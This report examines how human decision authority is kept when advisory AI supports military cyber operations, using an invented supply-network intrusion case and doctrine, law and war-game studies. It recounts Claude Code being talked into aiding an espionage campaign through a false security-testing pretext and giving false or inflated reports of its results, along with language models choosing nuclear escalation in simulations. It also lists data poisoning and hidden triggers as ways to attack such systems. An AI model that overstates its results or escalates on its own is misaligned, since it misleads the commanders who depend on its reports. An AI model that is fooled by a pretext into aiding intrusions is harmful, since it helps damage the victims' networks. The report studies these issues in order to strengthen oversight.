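# Keeping the final decision with people when AI advises on military cyber operations

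## Military cyber operations, advisory AI and who decides

A military cyber operation is an action that armed forces take in or through computer networks to achieve a military objective. Some operations protect a force's own systems, for instance by blocking hostile traffic, while others enter an adversary's systems. Both kinds produce more data than people can read, and armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift network records, rank threats and propose actions. American officials say that a person must still make the decision. What this rule means in practice depends on who that person is and how much of the work the software has done before they decide.

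In this report, *advisory AI* means a decision-support system that supplies data, analysis or recommendations but has no authority to act on them. *Final decision authority* is the recognised power of a named person to approve, change or refuse an action before it takes effect. The *commander* is the person who holds that authority for a given action, whether an officer or a civilian official. The *reviewer* is the analyst or operator who checks the AI's output before it reaches the commander or before anyone acts on it.

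U.S. Cyber Command, the headquarters that defends American military networks and holds the military's offensive cyber tools, carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, or about 22 a day, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command supplied this count, and a single mission can involve many separate decisions.

### Defence, offence and the ground between

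*Cyberspace Operations* (2018), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff publication better known to specialists as Joint Publication 3-12, sorts military cyber operations into three kinds of mission. Network operations keep the Defense Department's information network running and secure against threats in general, for example by installing patches, encrypting stored data and setting up connections for deployed units. Defensive operations respond to a specific threat that has got past those protections or is about to. Offensive operations project power in and through foreign networks. The category depends on the intent of whoever issues the order, not on the technique, the unit or the type of military authority.

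Sorting operations by intent puts two very different activities in the defensive category. Internal defensive measures stay inside the defended network, where operators hunt for intruders, reroute traffic, and restore or isolate damaged machines. Response actions take place outside it, normally in foreign networks and without the permission of the affected system's owner. Some response actions can amount to a use of force, with physical damage.

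When asking who decides, it is clearer to classify cyber operations by whose systems they affect. In this sense, a *defensive cyber operation* protects one's own networks, and an *offensive cyber operation* gains access to, disrupts or damages an adversary's systems or data, whatever the motive. The doctrine gives this distinction some support, since response actions and offensive missions need the same kind of order.

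Other states may draw the line between defence and offence elsewhere. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, point out in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) that offensive cyber operations have no single accepted legal definition. They distinguish the two by initiative, so that defence reacts while offence goes after a specific target of the actor's choosing. Striking back at an intruder's server is hard to classify this way because it is both a reaction and an attack on a chosen target.

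Pouw and Pijpers also imagine two states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. One regards the operation as an "attack" under the law of armed conflict, so it must verify targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians. The other regards it as an ordinary military operation and does not consider itself bound by those rules. Two allied commanders could therefore disagree about what they must check before approving the same proposal.

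### The logistics-network case

An invented case makes the sequence easier to follow; all its details and numbers are illustrative. A military supply network carries requests for fuel and spare parts, and a permanent link connects it to the network of an ally that shares some of the same shipments. One night the traffic looks wrong. An advisory AI flags a suspected intrusion and proposes three actions:

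- (a) isolating 40 computers on the supply network;
- (b) cutting the link to the ally's network;
- (c) disabling a server abroad that appears to direct the intrusion.

Well before the alert, someone had decided what to watch for, and sensors had been recording log-ins, connections and file transfers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this part as an ordinary intelligence process, in which staff set requirements, collect, process and analyse data, pass the product to those who need it, and then judge how useful it was. In the invented case, the AI does most of the processing and much of the analysis. It groups the records, picks out 40 machines that have contacted the same foreign address, and marks the ally's link as the probable way in.

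The work then moves from analysis to options, which here are the three proposals. A reviewer compares them with the underlying records and passes them on, perhaps noting that the foreign server may be a machine the intruder hijacked from an uninvolved owner. The commander then approves, changes or refuses each proposal, and operators carry out the approved actions.

Assessment comes last, although for operations outside the defended network the Joint Chiefs want it to begin during planning. They separate measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. For proposal (a), measures of performance would cover whether operators cut off all 40 computers, and measures of effectiveness whether the intrusion stopped. Operators could isolate all 40 while the intruder continues from a computer not on the list. For proposal (c), even performance is hard to measure, because effects in cyberspace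 often leave no physical damage to inspect.

### Who may approve the three proposals

Proposal (a) is the simplest, at least in theory. Standing orders cover most first defensive steps inside the department's network because operators may need to take them at any hour, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff explicitly list isolation as a tactic. The command, service or agency that owns or operates the network can generally act on its own authority. The commander for (a) is therefore the officer responsible for the supply network, or a subordinate with delegated authority.

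Cutting the link in proposal (b) also happens on the force's own equipment, and a technician could do it just as fast, but it would partly affect an ally with its own chain of command and shipments to consider. A network owner's general authority does not cover defensive actions that would compromise operations outside the owner's responsibility, and a central headquarters coordinates actions whose effects reach that far. Proposal (b) therefore needs someone senior enough to weigh the alliance as well as the network, even though it looks like the smallest technical step of the three.

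Proposal (c) falls outside the standing orders. Action in foreign networks needs a separate mission order, and the Joint Chiefs ask for careful attention to its scope, its rules of engagement (the limits on when and how force may be used) and its measurable objectives. "Disabling" the server is also too vague to approve, because it could mean any of three effects that the doctrine defines separately. To degrade a target is to deny access to a stated share of its capacity, to disrupt it is to deny access completely for a time, and to destroy it is to deny access completely and irreparably.

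Two further points make (c) harder. The Joint Chiefs treat attribution, meaning identifying who is behind a threat, as crucial for action outside the defended network that goes beyond authorised self-defence, but the server only *appears* to direct the intrusion. Knocking out the server also goes further than they expect of defensive countermeasures abroad, which should as a rule be non-destructive, affect the malicious activity but not the machine behind it, and end when the threat ends.

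The American chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commanders of the major commands. In January 2026, Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead Cyber Command and now its head, submitted written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, published as *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. In them he called the decision to respond to a cyber attack in self-defence "a determination for our civilian leadership". The Siasat Daily, an Indian newspaper, reported that he made a broader statement at his confirmation hearing, that decisions to deploy offensive cyber tools rest with civilian leaders. This is the newspaper's paraphrase, and it quotes him directly only as saying that the command needs "the capability to do both" defence and offence.

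But in the written answers, Rudd also wants commanders close to the fighting to be able to use cyber tools at the lowest possible level, with deployed teams under the tactical control of the regional or task force commander they support. This is compatible with civilian control if civilians approve a mission and its limits while a military commander decides on individual actions within those limits. In that case, though, civilian leaders decide only on the mission and its limits, and the person who approves an action against a particular server may well be a colonel.

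Asked about contractors, Rudd also cited a department policy under which only federal military personnel conduct operations that involve the planned use of destructive capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities. The policy limits who may carry out such operations, and it would be a stretch to read it as a rule about what software may do.

The level at which offensive cyber operations must be approved has changed over the years, and delegation rules can move a decision several ranks without any change to the software. An earlier edition of the doctrine called for national-level approval, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* recorded when that text came to light. During Donald Trump's first term, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 relaxed the rules on using cyber weapons. The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows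 to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails* reported that Katie Sutton, then the nominee for the Pentagon's senior cyber policy post, cited the directive when she promised to reassess the policies again. The doctrine has also been updated. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) described a newer edition that its reporters had seen. The public 2018 text is therefore a good guide to how approvals work but a weaker guide to exactly who can give them in 2026.

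### What advisory AI does, and where it stops

In 2000 the researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that can be automated into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A system might collect data without human help and still leave every action to a person.

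Advisory AI belongs in the first two stages and in part of the third. In the logistics-network case, the AI collects and sorts the traffic records (stage one), infers an intrusion from them (stage two), and lists and ranks the three proposals (part of stage three). The commander chooses among the proposals, and the operators carry out stage four.

A second framework puts the boundary in nearly the same place. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) use the OODA loop, a military model in which a decision-maker observes, orients, decides and acts. They argue that decision-support systems mainly help with observing and orienting, by turning raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and then speed up deciding by generating, evaluating and ranking courses of action. In their Lieber Institute article, Pouw and Pijpers give examples from cyber operations, where such systems rank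 targets, simulate possible attack routes and model how civilian and military systems depend on each other. They write that these systems do not execute attacks autonomously.

Advising and deciding are harder to separate at the third stage. A commander who receives three proposals can refuse them all, but may never think of a fourth. In the invented case, watching the intruder quietly for another hour is a real option, but it is missing from the list. Software that has only advised, with no authority to act, has then shaped the decision a good deal.

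People who discuss these systems usually describe the human part with a different set of terms, which concern the single action:

- With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens.
- With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a *human out of the loop*, nobody has a part in the single action, although people built the system and chose to switch it on.

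Under proposal (a), an officer is in the loop if the 40 computers stay connected until the officer agrees to isolate them. If the system starts isolating them and an operator can stop it, the operator is on the loop. If the system isolates them overnight and staff find out only in the morning, the staff were out of the loop. Only the first arrangement is advisory AI, because the other two need a system with the power to act, usually under *pre-authorisation*, which is approval that a commander gives in advance for a defined class of actions under stated limits.

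Human involvement may vary over the course of one operation. Pouw and Pijpers think that humans generally remain in the loop during planning, but that the quality of oversight falls during target selection, execution and monitoring. Their legal analysis is preliminary and not based on measurements. If they are right, the pattern is worrying because oversight is weakest in the phases closest to the operation's effect.

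### What the services report

Wanda Jones-Heath, the principal cyber adviser of the Department of the Air Force, told a cybersecurity conference on 14 October 2026 that AI may present data and information but that a human must always make the decision. "We cannot let AI make decisions," she said, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. Her examples were network analysis and threat hunting in security operations centres, where staff monitor networks around the clock. Both tasks fall within the first two stages. She also wanted operators to keep up the skills to work without AI. MeriTalk's report of her speech gives no detail on how a centre would enforce the principle that humans decide.

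The Army has gone further. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the unit started with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel, and a handful of work roles, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team, the kind of unit that defends military networks, with agents in the roles. Staff train the agents, run them in a closed test environment and gradually give them access to the Army's part of the defence network.

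Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that the agents work on defending, securing and attacking networks. For each task, the staff ask whether an agent can do it alone or whether a human should still check. MeriTalk (2026) reported from the same event that, according to Eubank, all work currently has a human in the loop, and people check the agents' output every day and retrain the agents where necessary. Ceder adds in *Military Times* that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may go on to perform a task unsupervised.

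Jones-Heath treats the human decision as a fixed requirement, whereas Eubank, whose position sounds similar, treats it as the current arrangement. He spoke openly of reducing the guardrails step by step as the agents prove themselves. The Army's separate Project Griffin, which is to buy agents that respond to intrusions within limits set by human operators, also suggests a move toward giving agents more autonomy.

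Eubank's published remarks do not make clear what he means by "in the loop." Strictly, the phrase means that a person approves each action before it takes effect. A daily check of an agent's work would meet that definition if the agent's actions took effect only after the check. If the check instead reviews what the agent did the day before, the person is supervising the work but not deciding anything in advance. This difference matters a great deal when the task is isolating 40 computers, though little when it is sorting log files.

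Almost everything public about the task force comes from Eubank's remarks at an Army association conference in Washington on 12 October 2026. Three outlets covered the remarks, but none independently confirmed his account or cited an outside evaluation. He said that no agent had strayed so far, but he did not say in any of the three reports how the command would know. He also said that an agent finished in two days what had taken an analytic support officer six months. Ceder repeats this claim without describing the task or comparing the quality of the results. A commander can simply report that the task force exists, how it is staffed and what procedures it follows, but it would take a test to establish how often the agents are wrong and how often the daily checks catch their errors.

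## Why a person should take the final decision

Eubank's plan to loosen the checks on the Army's agents as they prove reliable makes sense if people are there to catch mistakes, because a reliable enough agent would make few. It makes less sense if the law requires a human judgement or if someone has to answer for the result, because better test scores don't change either requirement. The reason for leaving the final decision to a person therefore determines when, if ever, an armed force may stop doing so.

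Supporters of the rule base their arguments on law, responsibility, context and error, and each argument applies to a different set of actions. Critics reply that human approval protects nobody if the software has already shaped the choice.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions attackers must take to spare civilians. It assigns the most detailed of these to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Most rules in this body of law address states, but Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), counts this phrase among the few places where the rules clearly imply a human decision-maker. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, customary rules on precautions bind states outside the treaty,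 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also cites these rules in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned on military decision support.

Three duties matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell military objectives apart from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Verification* requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is what they believe it is.

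All three are difficult when the target is a server. Pouw and Pijpers note in their Lieber Institute article that nothing visible connects a server or an internet address to its users or its function, that the function can change, and that intruders hide behind intermediary machines. Much of the infrastructure is also *dual-use*, serving military and civilian users at once. Suppose the foreign server in proposal (c) relays the intruder's commands and also runs a clinic's appointment system. The commander has to establish that the server is still relaying commands, decide whether that use makes it a military objective, and weigh the clinic's patients against the value of stopping the intrusion. Software can estimate how many appointments would be lost, but patients and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to judge whether the loss is excessive.

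The ICRC concludes that people must make such legal determinations and cannot transfer responsibility for them to a program. It does not object to software as an aid. Planners have to assess information from all available sources, and a good system may help them do so. But the ICRC thinks that relying only on one system's output would probably not satisfy that duty.

One could object that these rules exist to protect civilians, so if software verified targets more accurately than tired officers do, insisting on the officer would defeat the purpose. Greipl explains the appeal of this objection by noting that lawyers tend to imagine a rational, unbiased decision-maker in control of the technology, and technology companies promise much the same qualities in their products. She answers that the products are not neutral either. A system that detects threats from the way people walk may flag a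 civilian who uses a walking aid, because its developers had too narrow an idea of normal movement. This is a good answer for present systems, but better data might weaken it. The ICRC's reply rests on who can be accountable rather than on accuracy, so here the legal argument depends on the argument from responsibility.

The bigger limit is that the detailed precautions apply only to attacks, which Article 49 of the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. Striking back therefore counts, but only if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Lawyers disagree over whether a loss of function without physical harm is damage, and whether data are objects. On a narrow reading, copying files or blocking a server for an hour is a military operation but not an attack, so the general duty to take constant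 care to spare civilians applies but the detailed precautions do not. Pouw and Pijpers worry that states will design operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack.

They also think it reasonable to assume that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations take place outside armed conflict, where human rights law and other peacetime rules apply instead. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses one of the other legal problems that arise there, in which a state uses force because it honestly but wrongly believes that it is under attack. Lawyers dispute whether such a mistake can justify the response, and most of their debate concerns cyberattacks. The dispute could extend to a commander who disables an innocent owner's server on an AI's advice.

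The best-known argument that a person should take the final decision applies to only a small part of cyber operations. It does not apply when a force disconnects its own computers.

### Who answers for the result

The argument from responsibility applies whether or not there is a war, and whether or not the action meets the legal definition of an attack. When an action goes wrong, somebody should have to explain it and, if they acted badly, face discipline or prosecution, and a program can do neither. A person who knows they will have to answer for a decision also has a reason to look at it carefully.

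In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, does not cover systems that only analyse intelligence or rank options. They want the directive to require that a specific person in the chain of command be accountable for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force.

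But naming a person to approve decisions may only settle in advance who takes the blame. Imagine that at three in the morning a reviewer receives the proposal to isolate 40 computers, along with a half-page summary and a queue of other alerts. She approves it, which stops a unit's fuel requests. The inquiry finds her name on the approval, but not the names of the officer who put only one reviewer on the night shift or the official who accepted the system's error rate. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

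Citing earlier work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the system takes the blame personally if the override goes wrong, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI. Elish's account differs on who gets the blame after a bad approval, and organisations probably differ too. Either outcome weakens the argument from responsibility, since the person blamed in Elish's case had little control, and an operator who blames the AI can avoid answering for a decision they controlled.

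The best reply is to match each person's responsibility to the power they had. It is fair to hold the reviewer to account only if she had the information, the time and the practical freedom to refuse. An inquiry can establish this only from records of what she saw. Others must also answer for their own parts. The ICRC places responsibility on commanders and other superiors as well as on the individual, and Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to assign it explicitly for design, deployment and operation. On this view, the night reviewer's superiors bear much more of the responsibility than she does. It would also help if the organisation treated a reasonable but mistaken refusal no more harshly than a reasonable but mistaken approval.

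This reply saves the argument but narrows its conclusion. Responsibility requires a named person with real power over the outcome, but it does not by itself require that person to approve the isolation of each computer. An officer who pre-authorises a class of actions under clear limits can answer for the consequences just as well as one who approves each action separately.

### What the data leave out

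Network records show which machines connected, when, and how much data they sent, but rarely why. In the logistics-network case, the ally's engineers might have called that afternoon to say they were moving files to a new server. An intelligence agency might be watching the foreign server and would lose a source if it went offline. Diplomats might be negotiating with the government of the country where the server is located. An advisory AI that has only the traffic records would rank its three proposals without any of this information.

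Engineers could give the system some of the missing facts, but agencies will keep others out on purpose. An agency that protects a source will not copy its plans into a supply network's monitoring tool. However, a junior officer on a night shift may know no more than the system does. The argument therefore supports leaving the decision to a person who has the right access, or who at least knows whom to call. It gives little reason to require approval from just any person.

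Escalation is harder to assess because it depends on how an adversary will react, which no database records. Researchers have used war games, in which language models play governments in a crisis, to test whether a model would give sound advice about escalation if it had the relevant facts.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) established the method that later studies followed. In each simulation, one language model ran eight nations, which chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The actions ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and one of the three scenarios began with a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a simulated nation used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are now several generations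 old, so the study is of interest mainly for its method.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argued that the alarm was premature. They repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, ran each version ten times, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. With the default instructions, the average escalation score was 6.37. Adding an instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut it to 2.76, a fall of 57%. Reducing the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut it by 48%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

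The experiments covered only one model, and some escalation remained under every treatment. Still, the results count against treating escalation as a fixed trait of language models. They also pose a problem for anyone who wants the software to decide, because if a sentence or two of instructions can halve the aggressiveness of the advice, whoever writes those instructions is making policy, perhaps without knowing it.

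The concern remains with more recent models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intended action that it did not have to take. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The available actions included eight concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, but no model chose one.

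GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, which is the most useful result for a crisis adviser. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Only one of the three all-out nuclear wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two happened because a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum.

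Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models to recommend a course of action, a task closer to advising a leader than to playing one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI built the test from 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and added framing sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

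In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. All five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

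A commander who asked once would never see this inconsistency. The researchers ran the models at a high temperature, which encourages variation, so an operator could probably get steadier answers with a lower setting. But steadier answers aren't necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often. In a separate check on a small sample, the researchers added "none of the above" to the options, and models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others. When models chose it, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, so the fixed list had left out advice that a commander might want.

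Even the language of a question can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same decision in a fictional contest over a resource called "oranium" and changed only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Most of these studies lack a human comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) provides one by giving six models the same briefings and options as students in four crisis simulations at American universities. Depending on the model, 25% to 54% of choices matched the students' in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both students and models chose more severe actions as the crisis went on. The models still explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, so a commander may learn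 little from a reassuring rationale about how forceful the recommended action is. The students are a weak standard because they were not practising officials and nobody established that their choices were good.

On this evidence, a model's advice can change with the wording, the language, a deadline or another run, even when the adversary has not changed. The evidence does not establish that models escalate more than people do. A person who knows the situation has to notice when the advice changes for such reasons. None of these experiments tested whether people do notice, and findings about nuclear crises may not apply to a decision about one server.

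### One fault, many actions

The argument from error is that an AI system's mistakes can cluster, even though a good system may make fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of 10,000 monthly security alerts come from a harmless software update that looks like an intrusion. If 50 analysts share the alerts equally and one of them misreads the update, that analyst gets about 6 alerts wrong. If a single model handles all the alerts and makes the same mistake, it gets 300 wrong, possibly on the same night and across every base that received the update.

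The system's judgement about the 40 computers in proposal (a) could be an error of this type. If the foreign address they all contacted belongs to a supplier's update service, the system is wrong about all 40, and a reviewer who properly investigates one machine may discover the mistake for the whole group. Fixing one model is also faster than retraining 50 analysts. An undetected fault does more harm as the system repeats it, so it is important that someone checks early.

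Testing before deployment will not find every such fault. The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate, and that an error in one function can carry through to all the later ones. In a conflict, an opponent also wants the system to fail. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways to cause failure, including corrupting training data, falsifying sensor readings and planting hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen trigger. They report that researchers have observed such failures in experiments, which is weaker evidence than an incident in the field.

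One case of overstated findings comes from a real operation. In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state and named it GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The operators got the model to cooperate by pretending to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences.

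Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, mainly to approve the move from scouting a network to exploiting a weakness, authorise the use of stolen credentials, and decide which data to take. These reviews were short. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on it.

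Claude's reports to the operators were often unreliable. They included supposedly obtained credentials that did not work and publicly available information presented as critical discoveries. The operators had to validate every claimed result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time. Anthropic is describing the misuse of its own product, gives no rate for the false claims, and could see only the part of the campaign that ran through Claude. The models in use now are also newer.

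The same case is also an argument against close human control, since the group broke into important networks with very little of it. But an AI's false claims do less harm in spying than in a military operation. Spies can try another password if a stolen one fails. If a commander acts on a false claim and disables the wrong server, the damage is done before anyone learns of the mistake.

A second objection is that the check need not be human. A short script can test whether a password works, and a separate program could look up who owns an address. This seems right, so the argument from error strictly supports an independent check, whether by a person or a program. Amoroso and colleagues defend the human as a fail-safe because people easily recognise some things that fool machines. Their evidence concerns perception, and it is not obvious that people have a similar advantage with a table of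 network connections. A reviewer's advantage there is more likely to come from sources the model did not use, such as a telephone call to the supplier. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary adds little independent checking.

### When the human decision is only formal

All four arguments depend on the person still being able to change the outcome. Amoroso and colleagues think that in practice the person often can't, which leaves what they call "a procedural façade of control". They trace much of the problem to a shortage of time, which can arise in two ways.

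Some situations leave little time to decide. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and some planners hope that AI will detect launches faster and give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues respond that a false alarm would be so dangerous that people would have to check the AI's output, which could take up the time saved.

In other cases the organisation creates the shortage. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select bombing targets in Gaza, citing investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to anonymous sources in those investigations, output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although the system was known to be wrong in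 roughly 10% of cases. Amoroso and colleagues treat these accounts as allegations. The accounts concern bombing, but the same pressure could arise just as easily in a cyber operations centre that measures its reviewers by the number of alerts they clear.

More time would not solve everything, because one system can merge several steps that different people used to take, as the ICRC describes. In the logistics-network case, one analyst might once have grouped the records, another identified the suspicious machines, and a third worked out how the intruder got in. Each could have raised a doubt. If the AI does all of this, the commander receives a finished plan and in effect decides only whether to trust the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". For this reason, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI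 in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution against the word "support", which presupposes that the software strengthens the human role. People's bias toward accepting automated suggestions makes the problem worse.

A commander can still make a real decision when someone else has narrowed the options. Human staff also give commanders a short list, and people still consider the choice the commander's own. But a commander can ask a staff officer what she left out and why, and different officers leave out different things. A single AI model may frame the choice similarly for every commander who uses it, and its explanation may not reveal what shaped the list.

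The critics also want to keep the decision with people. Amoroso and colleagues propose that decision-makers be able to assess whether the system's inferences are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. The ICRC asks for time to deliberate and a second source to check the output against. These conditions are demanding but concrete, and an officer who meets them does more than sign off on the system's advice.

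Sometimes nobody will be able to check the AI's advice properly before approving it. The ICRC accepts that users of a complex system may be willing to examine its output and still be unable to. Greipl doubts that time limits and similar safeguards are enough, because assumptions enter much earlier, when people choose what to fund and which data to use. In such cases, requiring a person's approval may do harm by letting the organisation believe that the advice has been checked. It would be more honest to use the system only to describe the situation and have people work out the options, or to keep it out of that decision. The ICRC is most cautious about tools that recommend actions or make predictions.

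The objection therefore holds where a person's approval is only a formality, which may be true of many real arrangements. It does not show that the software should decide, because software that its users cannot check is also a poor choice for making the decision.

### What the arguments cover in the logistics-network case

The arguments give different reasons for human decision on each of the three proposals.

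| Argument | (a) Isolate 40 computers | (b) Cut the link to the ally | (c) Disable the server abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The rules on attacks do not apply to a force's own machines | The rules on attacks do not apply, though agreements with the ally may | Applies in armed conflict if damage is likely; disputed for a temporary loss of function; other law applies in peacetime |
| Responsibility | Applies, but an officer who sets limits in advance can satisfy it | Applies, and the ally will expect a named person to explain | Applies fully, to the person who approves and to those who set the mission |
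| Context | Limited, mainly which machines carry urgent requests | Strongest reason, since the ally's situation is missing from the records | Strong, because of escalation, intelligence sources and the server's real owner |
| Error | Strongest reason, since one false inference affects all 40 | Applies to the claim that the intruder came through the link | Applies to attribution, where a mistake harms an outsider |

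The case for a separate human decision has the broadest support in proposal (c), even if lawyers conclude that a brief disruption is not an attack. For (b), the case depends mostly on context, so approval by a network technician who knows nothing about the alliance would add little. The case is weakest for (a), because operators can reconnect a computer they isolated by mistake, and waiting for approval may let the intruder spread. Combining an independent check on the common cause with limits that a responsible officer has set beforehand might meet every argument that applies to (a) without a separate approval for each machine.

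## Sorting decisions by how much a person must do

An armed force that wants different limits for different actions has to write down, before an alert arrives, which actions the software may only suggest, which it may prepare for a person to approve, and which it may carry out. Otherwise the staff on duty will improvise the limits or use the supplier's default settings.

### Rating every action the AI might propose

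Sorting starts with a list of everything the AI could propose. Staff should build it from the commands that the connected tools accept, because a list based on the uses planners had in mind will be too short. A tool that can isolate one computer can usually isolate a thousand, so each entry needs details such as how many machines, for how long and on whose network. The list should also include proposals to keep watching an intruder. Anything not on the list stays advice-only until someone has rated it.

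Staff then rate each action on six points:

- *effect*, meaning what stops working if the action succeeds, and what stops working if the AI was wrong;
- *reversibility*, meaning how fast operators can restore the earlier state, and what people will have lost by then;
- *reach*, meaning whether the effects stay inside the force's own network;
- *legal status*, meaning which body of law applies and who holds the authority to order the action;
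- *certainty about who is responsible* for the activity, where the action depends on knowing that;
- *time available*, meaning how much worse the situation gets while people deliberate.

The ratings determine which of four levels applies. Under *advice only*, the software describes the situation and may list options, and people write any order themselves. Under *approval of each action* (a person in the loop), the software prepares the exact command, which waits until a named person releases it. Under *pre-authorisation with a veto* (a person on the loop), the software announces each action and goes ahead unless someone stops it within a set time. Under *automatic action* (a person out of the loop), the software acts at once within pre-authorised limits, and people read the record afterwards.

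Automatic action is already ordinary in parts of network defence. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, gives an example in which a system detects an abnormal access pattern during a simulated attack and ends the user's connection.

Legal status should be checked first and can rule out automation by itself, because an officer who has no authority to order an action can't pass that authority to a program. The worst rating, rather than the average, should then set the limit, so that an irreversible action isn't automated just because it is cheap and quick. Time should be considered last, and urgency may move an action to a faster level only if the other five ratings allow that level. Without this rule, every action would become automatic in a crisis because all of them would be urgent.

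An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls for similar sorting, with rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions, contained from uncontained effects, and narrow from broad consequences. That is a good start, but it leaves out legal authority and attribution, on which proposals (a) and (c) in the logistics-network case differ most.

### The three proposals, sorted

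The ratings below are illustrative, like the case itself.

| | (a) Isolate 40 computers | (b) Cut the link to the ally | (c) Disable the server abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Holds up requests from those machines | Stops shared shipment data for two forces | Stops the intruder's commands and anything else the server does |
| Reversibility | Minutes, though some requests can't wait | Minutes for the link, longer for the ally's trust | Unknown until someone defines "disable" |
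| Reach | Own network | An ally's operations | A third country, perhaps an uninvolved owner |
| Legal status | Standing orders | Beyond the network owner's general authority | Needs a separate mission order |
| Certainty about who is responsible | Hardly matters | Matters little, if the link really is the way in | Essential, and so far weak |
| Time available | Minutes | Minutes to an hour | Hours or more, once operators contain the intrusion |
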